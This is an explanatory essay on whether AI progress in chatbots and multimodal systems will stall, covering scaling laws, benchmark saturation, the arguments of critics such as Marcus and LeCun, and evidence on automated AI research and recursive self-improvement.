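# Diminishing Returns and AI Winters: Will Progress in Chatbots and Multimodal Systems Stall?

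## What a stall in AI progress would be

Chatbots have improved quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the improvement came from scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger models. Researchers and investors now disagree about how long this can continue. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April, opens its list of findings with "AI capability is not plateauing". In November the panel of AI100, a Stanford study of the field repeated every five years, concluded that scaling is running into limits of data and compute, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

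The two statements can both be true, because the April sentence concerns what the best systems can do, while the panel was writing about the inputs needed to make them do more. Toby Walsh of UNSW Sydney was involved in both. He sits on the AI Index's steering committee and, as Constantin noted in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), on the AI100 panel. A prediction that AI will stall may refer to the systems' abilities, the inputs or investors' patience, and evidence for one kind of stall is often no evidence for the others.

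### How developers make and improve a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm then calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, since all of these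 help with prediction.

Engineers measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to past training runs, predict a model's loss from the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the model. Effective compute also takes better algorithms into account. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from those algorithms, so a method that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles it. Smaller models can sometimes outperform larger ones. Stanford HAI describes a genomics model with 200 million parameters that outperformed one nearly 200 times larger, though a specialist model is weak evidence about chatbots.

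A pre-trained model only continues text, so developers train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers to make it behave like an assistant. Most now add reasoning training, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers to problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one such method, called GRPO, for its R1 model, released in January 2025. GRPO compares groups of the model's outputs against fixed rules and needs no second model to act as critic, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026).

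Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two of them reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes outputs like the correct attempts more likely and outputs like the wrong ones less likely. The full method also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This training therefore requires problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. A program must also be able to check the answers, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for legal arguments.

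A model trained to reason usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This takes inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. Developers can improve performance without changing the model's parameters by letting it work longer or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for instance, adjusts its effort to the difficulty of the task. Developers pay for inference compute every time the model answers a question, whereas they pay for training compute once per model.

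A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. In a common design, one component cuts a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers in the same form the model uses for words. A single network then processes both. The model can take in sound the same way, in short slices. Using more kinds of data widens the range of tasks and adds a new supply of training data as fresh text runs short. A vision-language-action model also outputs commands for a robot.

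AI models that accept images can still misread them. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the top model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to a Stanford HAI report. Because abilities are this uneven, progress may well stop in one area and continue in another.

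### Diminishing returns, plateau and winter

Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of input buys a smaller improvement than the one before. This is compatible with steady progress, provided the inputs grow fast enough. Take an imaginary model whose ability A rises by one point whenever its training compute C rises tenfold:

A = log₁₀ C

The gain from one extra unit of compute is then proportional to 1/C, so at a hundred times the compute, the same extra unit adds a hundredth as much. Stanford HAI estimated that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, the imaginary model gains log₁₀ 3.3, or about 0.52 points, every year without slowing, though after four years it needs about 119 times the compute it began with. If growth drops to 1.5 times a year, the gain falls to about 0.18 points a year, even though the relation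 between compute and ability has not changed.

The example assumes a logarithmic curve for simplicity, and the curves that researchers have fitted to real models differ in shape. But the example still shows why arguments about returns so often turn into arguments about money: somebody has to pay for the next multiplication of resources.

A plateau is a period of about two years or more in which the best systems gain little on tests that still have room for improvement. The two-year threshold is a convention, but a threshold of a few months would count every gap between major releases as a plateau, because developers release models at irregular intervals. The definition refers to the best systems because one company's progress can stall while the field keeps improving. Meta's score on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by having people vote between their answers, flattened after early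 2025, while other companies' scores kept rising. Stanford HAI attributed the flattening to a slowdown in Meta's competitive releases.

The ability of AI systems could level off while their use and revenue kept growing, so growing revenue is weak evidence against a plateau. Passenger jets cruise at about the same speed as in the 1960s, but air traffic has multiplied since then. If no developer ever released a better chatbot than today's, businesses would still have years of work fitting the existing ones to their needs. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of organisations use AI in some way, but the deployment of agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, remains in single-digit percentages across nearly all business functions. The current boom is not a clean example of growth without improving ability, because both have been rising. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) describes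 AI companies' revenue as growing at historically fast rates, with compute costs rising alongside.

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for and interest in AI, whether or not the technology is improving. The term dates from a panel discussion in 1984, and the second of two major winters is often dated from 1987 to 2000. Research continued to advance during that winter. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, a design that speech recognition and translation products relied on about two decades later.

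Investors can also take fright at a technical success. After DeepSeek released R1, major US technology shares lost over a trillion dollars in value. Stanford HAI links the fall to investors' concern that more efficient training could undermine existing business models. The fall was temporary, so it was not an AI winter. Even a large drop in spending might not be one. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion for 2025, up 130% on the year before, which implies about $253 billion for 2024. Investment could halve from its 2025 level and still be above the 2024 figure. Whether such a fall counted as a winter would depend mostly on how long it lasted.

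In everyday use, "stall" covers both a plateau in ability and a winter in funding. They can occur separately, but each makes the other more likely. As returns fall, each further gain costs more. If investors won't pay for it, compute stops growing and ability may level off. A plateau could also come first and disappoint investors, who then leave. A more efficient algorithm would make both less likely, since it achieves the same gain with less compute.

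### The ceiling of a benchmark

Researchers track ability by comparing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, so they cannot pass 100. Suppose one model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and its successor answers 99. The successor may be slightly better or far better, but only the three questions that the older model missed could reveal a gain. Stanford HAI uses the term "saturation" for scores so high that a test can no longer distinguish between models. On a chart, the line climbs and then flattens just below the maximum. A real plateau in ability would also produce a flat line, which is why the definition above requires tests on which scores can still rise.

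The highest score a model can realistically reach on a benchmark is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Across nine widely used benchmarks, Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions from 2%, on a set of mathematics questions, to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The 42% figure probably overstates the share of invalid questions in GSM8K. The chart behind it labels the measure "Precision@50", which ordinarily means the share of the fifty most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty, in which case the rate across the whole test would be lower.

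A test can still have room for improvement when the reported result is near 100%. The AI Index expresses many results as a percentage of a human baseline, so 105% means a model did 5% better than people. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, the best result rose from about 60% of that baseline to nearly 100% within a year. The share of tasks solved was lower, at about 76% for GPT-5.1 in the Index's November 2025 figure, which left roughly a quarter of the tasks unsolved.

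Benchmarks can also overstate progress. If a test's questions have leaked into the training data, a model can score well by recalling the answers, so rising scores may hide a plateau.

The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test, but harder tests fill up as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that its makers designed to be difficult for AI, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. Another remedy is a scale with no top. The Arena leaderboard turns people's votes into ratings modelled on those of chess, in which only the difference between two players has a meaning. In March 2026 the best models of four companies stood within 25 points of one another. Under the standard chess formula a 25-point lead corresponds to winning

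1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)) ≈ 0.54

of the votes, which is barely better than a coin toss. This closeness tells us that the companies are level with each other, and nothing about whether they are all still moving. The leading score had in fact gone from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503. Arena ratings have their own weakness, since companies can tune models to the tastes of the people who vote there.

### Three views of what comes next

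Some expect progress to stall because good training text will run out and returns will fall until no one is willing to pay for further gains. They expect a plateau, possibly followed by an AI winter. Others expect gains to continue because video, robots and AI systems that do AI research will provide new sources of improvement as the older ones weaken. A third group expects progress to slow without collapsing. The AI100 panel seems closest to this group, since Constantin reports that it looks to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason for the next phase.

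Much of the disagreement is about a few questions of fact. One is how steeply returns to scaling fall, and whether reasoning training renews them or only delays the decline. Another is whether today's investors could pull out as the funders of the 1970s and 1980s did, since a forecast of steady gains assumes that someone keeps paying for more compute. Hopes for new modalities depend on whether models can learn anything from pictures, sound and robots' experience that they can't learn from text. If a plateau has already begun, it should be visible in scores on tests where models still have room to improve.

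## The case that progress will stall

The case for a stall rests mainly on the arguments of three researchers. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks, and left Meta in late 2025 to co-found a company called AMI Labs. Sara Hooker used to run the research lab of Cohere, a developer of language models. They started from different complaints, but their arguments fit together:

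1. Marcus argues that scaling makes a model better at predicting words, which is not the same as understanding what the words are about.
2. He adds that a system without understanding fails on cases unlike its training data, so it stays unreliable however fluent it becomes.
3. LeCun argues that text carries too little information about the physical world to teach a model how that world works.
4. He also argues that a system that predicts one word after another cannot plan, because planning requires predicting what an action will do.
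5. Hooker argues that newer small models keep overtaking older large ones, so size is a poor lever on performance.
6. If all this is right, developers who go on enlarging language models will pay more and more for gains that level off short of human ability.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. A method's limit may be well above its current performance, and developers who expect to reach that limit can change the method.

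### Understanding and reliability

Marcus made his argument in an essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws that described a model's error in predicting words. Marcus objected that nobody had shown that comprehension improves as this error falls. He also pointed out that, like Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, the scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding.

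One of his examples came from tests that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They described a thirsty person with a bad cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. This is grammatical and follows the pattern of many stories about poison, even though grape juice is harmless.

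As a remedy, Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables. The rule x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values that appear in no training set. A network trained on examples may give good answers only for inputs close to those examples. His best evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so memorising a map doesn't help. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

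Single failures such as the grape juice story are weak evidence for a permanent limit, because later models usually get the published examples right. In 2026 Marcus has focused more on how developers achieved their gains. In an interview described in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with ordinary programming and will not admit it. Part of the support for this claim comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code the company published by mistake in March. The code had more than 500,000 lines and did not include the model. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. That proportion doesn't measure how much of the useful work the surrounding code does, but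 it makes the gains since 2023 poor evidence for scaling alone.

It also changes what Marcus's argument implies. If developers have adopted part of his remedy, the limits of pure scaling need not stop them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September, was a genuine advance. He felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of unfamiliar game environments, and said the main unknown was how robust that ability is. His argument is about which methods produce progress, and one can accept it without expecting a plateau.

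### Text, the physical world and planning

LeCun supports his claim about text with some arithmetic, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* on 30 November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens come to 90 terabytes. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second:

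16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So a small child has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models take from text.

But bytes are a crude measure of how much there is to learn, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next, while written text already condenses what people know. People blind from birth also grow up with ordinary intelligence, though they learn about the physical world through touch, sound and movement. And the comparison is an argument against training on text alone, whereas the leading developers already train on images, sound and video as well.

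LeCun's argument about planning applies regardless of how much data there is. He wants systems to contain a world model, a component that predicts what would follow from a proposed action in the present situation. A planner can then use the model to test several sequences of actions, compare the predicted results with the goal and choose the best one before acting. In a lecture at Brown University (2026), he called language models essentially a dead end, because their training does not supply such a component.

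In talks since 2023 LeCun has also used a formula to explain why he thinks word-by-word prediction fails on long tasks. Suppose every word has a small chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n words stays on course is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at one in a thousand, P is about 37% for 1,000 words and under 1% for 5,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The second assumption is the weak point, because models trained to reason often notice a mistake and go back.

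Practical experience gives some support to both sides. The Infobae columnist, who builds AI systems for businesses, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would stray from its task. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's new model could work for days without supervision, though he relied on launch material and early testers. Rules outside the model account for some of that improvement.

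LeCun has been careful about the scope of his claim in 2026. Speaking in Seoul, he granted that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a Paris conference he called language models "completely useless" for signals from video and industrial sensors, and blamed this for the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars. His company is selling an alternative and has raised over a billion dollars to build it. This financial interest doesn't justify dismissing his argument, but it makes support from people with less at stake worth looking for.

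### Small models that overtake large ones

Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. In an earlier essay on laws that regulate models by their training compute, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. The newer paper compares models submitted to a public leaderboard over two years. Dubach (2026) highlights two of its examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Hooker's former lab, outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

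These comparisons concern parameters, and the gap in training compute can be much narrower. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama-3 on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, which gives:

Llama-3: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP
Falcon: 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 38 × 10²³ FLOP

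Falcon was more than 22 times as large as Llama-3 but took only about five times the compute, because Meta made up for much of Llama-3's smaller size with more data. Falcon still performed worse despite the extra compute, so Hooker is right that better data and methods can outweigh a good deal of scaling.

The small models that beat larger ones are newer, and within one generation the larger model usually wins, as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 did against the 8-billion version. These results therefore do not show that size has stopped mattering. Hooker has documented a rapid fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. That is bad news for a company that hopes to stay ahead by owning the most chips, but it raises the whole field's effective compute, which makes a plateau less likely. She also warns that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not performance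 on real tasks, which weakens confident forecasts of a ceiling as much as those of steady gains.

### The walls of 2022 and 2024

The title of Marcus's 2022 essay said deep learning was hitting a wall, but the text said only that it was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He had some evidence, since researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had found that models larger than GPT-3 were not reliably better at truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. A Google paper had also found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. Gwern drew the opposite lesson from the same period in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, writing that the case for scaling had held up and recalling that many researchers had first dismissed GPT-3 as a huge expense for moderate gains.

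OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after Marcus's essay, and GPT-4 four months after that. The company reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, up from 70.0% for its predecessor. GPT-4 still invented facts, so Marcus's complaint about reliability still applied. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Most of it was, but the passage on diminishing returns was about the models of 2022 and was premature.

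In November 2024, The Information reported that improvement in the models behind ChatGPT appeared to be slowing and that Google faced similar trouble. OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3 and was not consistently better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that unnamed employees said training on synthetic data (text generated by other models) had made Orion too similar to those models. Anthropic had indefinitely postponed its largest model, Claude Opus 3.5, according to heise online's *The end of scaling*.

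Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, took this as a sign that AI's exponential growth might be coming to an end. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a post, "There is no wall" (quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, saying that he saw no levelling off but that it could come at any time.

One detail in the reports is evidence that scaling still works. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) reports that Orion matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training, and infers that the remaining 80% would add little. Finishing the run meant multiplying the compute by five, which would add log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7 points, to the previous section's imaginary model, whose ability is log₁₀ C. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3, which adds about 1.8 points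 on the same curve. Unbroken scaling would therefore have made Orion's gain over GPT-4 roughly this small, less than half of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. The real curve may differ, but the reports are at least as consistent with too small an increase in compute as with a failure of scaling.

The following year, a different method, reasoning training, brought large gains. OpenAI announced o3, which was trained this way, in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a month later. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay on the Orion reports and their aftermath, called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

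### Two disappointing releases in 2025

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its test results let us check the reports. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported a score of 62.5%, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, a far cheaper model with reasoning training, scored 87.3%. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and in April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service. More pre-training had improved the model's factual knowledge, but at a price that few customers would pay. The claim made in November that pre-training alone was losing its value therefore had good support, but the conclusion that AI was stalling did not, since reasoning training had produced much better results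 in mathematics.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, after Altman compared using it to consulting an expert with a doctorate. A component meant to send hard questions to a slower, more capable model failed on the first day, which made the answers worse. Many users also missed GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI quickly restored that model for paying customers. Critics, including Marcus, took the launch as a sign that progress was stalling. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and, if so, the launch was a poor test of scaling.

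According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later and reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Marcus disputed that Astra amounted to AGI, but he could no longer point to a plateau in performance.

### The claims of 2026

Recent claims of a limit, such as the AI100 panel's, tend to be narrower. In October, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many AI agents in parallel brings sharply diminishing returns. More agents get through many problems faster, but they can't solve much harder ones. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the piece, doubted that this matters much while the underlying models keep improving so steadily.

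Marcus's latest warning is largely financial, a forecast of a winter rather than a plateau. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 13 November that falling technology shares looked like a bubble bursting. He allowed that AI may be improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify the investment, and admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

Less than a year after these claims, some evidence is available. In November, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pre-trained models has improved over time, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. The improvement is evidence against the claim that pre-training has stopped working, but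 not against falling returns, because OpenAI has also been spending more. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI chose the measure itself.

### Early warnings and real limits

Each time someone announced between 2022 and 2025 that progress had hit a wall, substantial gains followed within about a year, so none of these announcements marked a plateau. That should lower our confidence in the next announcement, particularly if it rests on one disappointing release. How much it should lower our confidence that a limit exists depends on how likely we thought a plateau was. If the chance of one beginning in any given year were 10%, the probability of four years without one would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the chance were 50%, the probability would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that a stall was imminent, but only weak evidence against a modest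 risk every year.

The successive claims also concerned different things. The gains of 2025 came largely from reasoning training, so they do not refute the view that pre-training alone was no longer worth its cost, but they do show that a limit on one method need not delay progress for long. Optimists have misjudged the timing too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning had not replaced any radiologists.

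### Scores and usefulness

Sceptics reply that benchmark gains overstate gains in usefulness, because benchmarks consist of the checkable problems that suit reasoning training best. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, observes that AI has advanced most in fields with plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers, such as programming and weather forecasting. In medical research, feedback is slower and messier. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for trials, much as the physicists at Los Alamos had to wait for factories to produce uranium and plutonium for the atomic bomb. The physicists accounted for 4% of the bomb's cost.

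Some evidence supports this reply. Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become 'WeWork Of AI'* reports that Marcus cites a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that found limited productivity gains so far. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi found that the model solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, and that most users' reactions were negative.

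But a gap between scores and usefulness would be a plateau only if usefulness had stopped growing, and in programming it has not. Anthropic says that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code its engineers adopt, though this is the company's own count and a share of code does not measure output. Changes are slow to appear in productivity surveys because firms take years to reorganise around a new tool.

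At the end of 2024, Marcus bet money on this distinction with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The bet covers ten tasks that AI might perform by the end of 2027, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. In September 2026, Marcus knew of no system that had done any of them. Since then, Anthropic has reported a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which suggests that AI may soon be able to do the proof task.

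## The case that gains will continue through new modalities, robots and automated research

Optimists can expect AI to keep improving even if, as sceptics say, pre-training now yields less improvement per dollar and reasoning training may go the same way. They argue that any one method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all. The field as a whole keeps improving if a new method enters its fast phase before the last one flattens. This has happened at least once, when reasoning training took over from pre-training as the main source of gains. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that every once in a while "a new type of scaling is added to the training process".

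Optimists have three main candidates for the next source of gains: models that combine text with images, sound and video, robots that learn from acting, and AI systems that do AI research. Unlike the other two, AI systems that do research might also find later sources of gains.

### How the timing of new methods matters

Suppose that each method can eventually add 10 points of ability, and that by year t it has added

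10 / (1 + e^−(t − m))

points, where m is the year in which it improves fastest. In that year the method adds ability at a rate of 2.5 points a year. Three years later the rate is down to about 0.45. If a second method of the same size peaks three years after the first, the two together deliver about 3 points a year throughout the hand-over, and anyone who saw only the total would see a straight line.

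If the second method peaks eight years after the first, the combined rate stays below half a point a year for nearly two years, which is close to a plateau. Progress can also slow if a new method arrives on time but adds too little. If the second method can add only 2 points in total, the combined rate at that method's peak is just under 1 point a year, about a third of the earlier pace, and then falls.

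A steady trend in overall ability is weaker evidence about future progress than it looks, because the trend would be just as straight for a while if the current method were near the middle of its S-curve and no new method were ready to succeed it.

### Three meanings of "multimodal"

People who expect gains from multimodal models may mean more training data, new abilities or new customers. Each would protect against a different kind of stall.

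The hope for more data is closest to LeCun's position, since he expects a great deal from world models trained on video. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that its video generator, Veo 3, could do visual tasks it had not been trained for, such as solving simple mazes. They argued that video models may come to do for vision what language models did for text. More video data would postpone a plateau in general ability only if training on video also improves performance on tasks such as programming, which experiments on mixed training could test.

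New abilities can come from combining skills that a model already has. A model that writes code and reads a screen can build a web page, look at the result and correct what looks wrong. Five kinds of input and output make ten possible pairs, and a sixth kind would add five more. Many pairs are useless, but each useful one adds to what the best systems can do, so these gains can delay a plateau. Each combination tends to bring a one-time gain, though, because once the model can check its web pages visually, further progress depends on seeing or coding better.

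If film studios pay for generated video or warehouses pay for robots, AI companies will have more money for compute, which helps to prevent a winter. It helps to prevent a plateau only if more compute still makes models more capable. AI companies do seem to be getting more money to spend. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 when he wrote. But Anthropic, the fastest-growing of them, earns most of its money from programming and other text work, so these figures are little evidence that multimodal markets in particular are growing.

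Robots would draw on all three kinds of gain. David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay that human-written data was nearing its limits in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that AI should learn from the consequences of its own actions. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, expects a cycle in which robots working for customers collect the experience that improves the next version. This cycle is hard to start because nobody will buy many robots until they are fairly good. The gains from robots could be large but start late.

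### AI systems that do AI research

Automated research has more evidence to support it, mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code and documents by hand until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents that could write and edit entire files.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even an accurate share would be a poor guide to the speed of research, since the tasks Claude leads may be the easy ones.

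OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim also rested on the company's own measurement, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the money, but the chart doesn't measure how much research they produce. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to therandomarchivist, in *2027*, a personal blog. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,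 in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The strongest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's unpublished data and interviewing staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one open-ended scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as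 fast as before without AI's help.

The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR lists both caveats itself, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Much of the acceleration also comes from models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump in the spring and an otherwise unchanged pace.

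Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026) stresses this in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's share offering, when a story of accelerating progress was worth a lot of money. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. During the assessment, Amodei was publicly asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", which suggests he did not expect a stall.

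### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of individual researchers, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require three from algorithms, triple their earlier contribution. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, their yearly contribution would have to grow 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

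Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour when the compute for experiments is fixed:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

Doubling or tripling the pace of progress then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so effective labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates today's gain at tenfold. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelvefold in informal polls, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence.

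AI systems look much less impressive when tested directly as independent researchers. In one experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and other models had six days and a $3,000 budget to work on research questions from unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving the two agent-written papers 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help but were bad at choosing which ideas to spend time on and at noticing when an idea had failed.

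These findings are compatible with METR's view, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. A company can speed up a great deal if people choose the questions and agents do the rest. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. As long as that holds, human judgement limits how far the acceleration can go.

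### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

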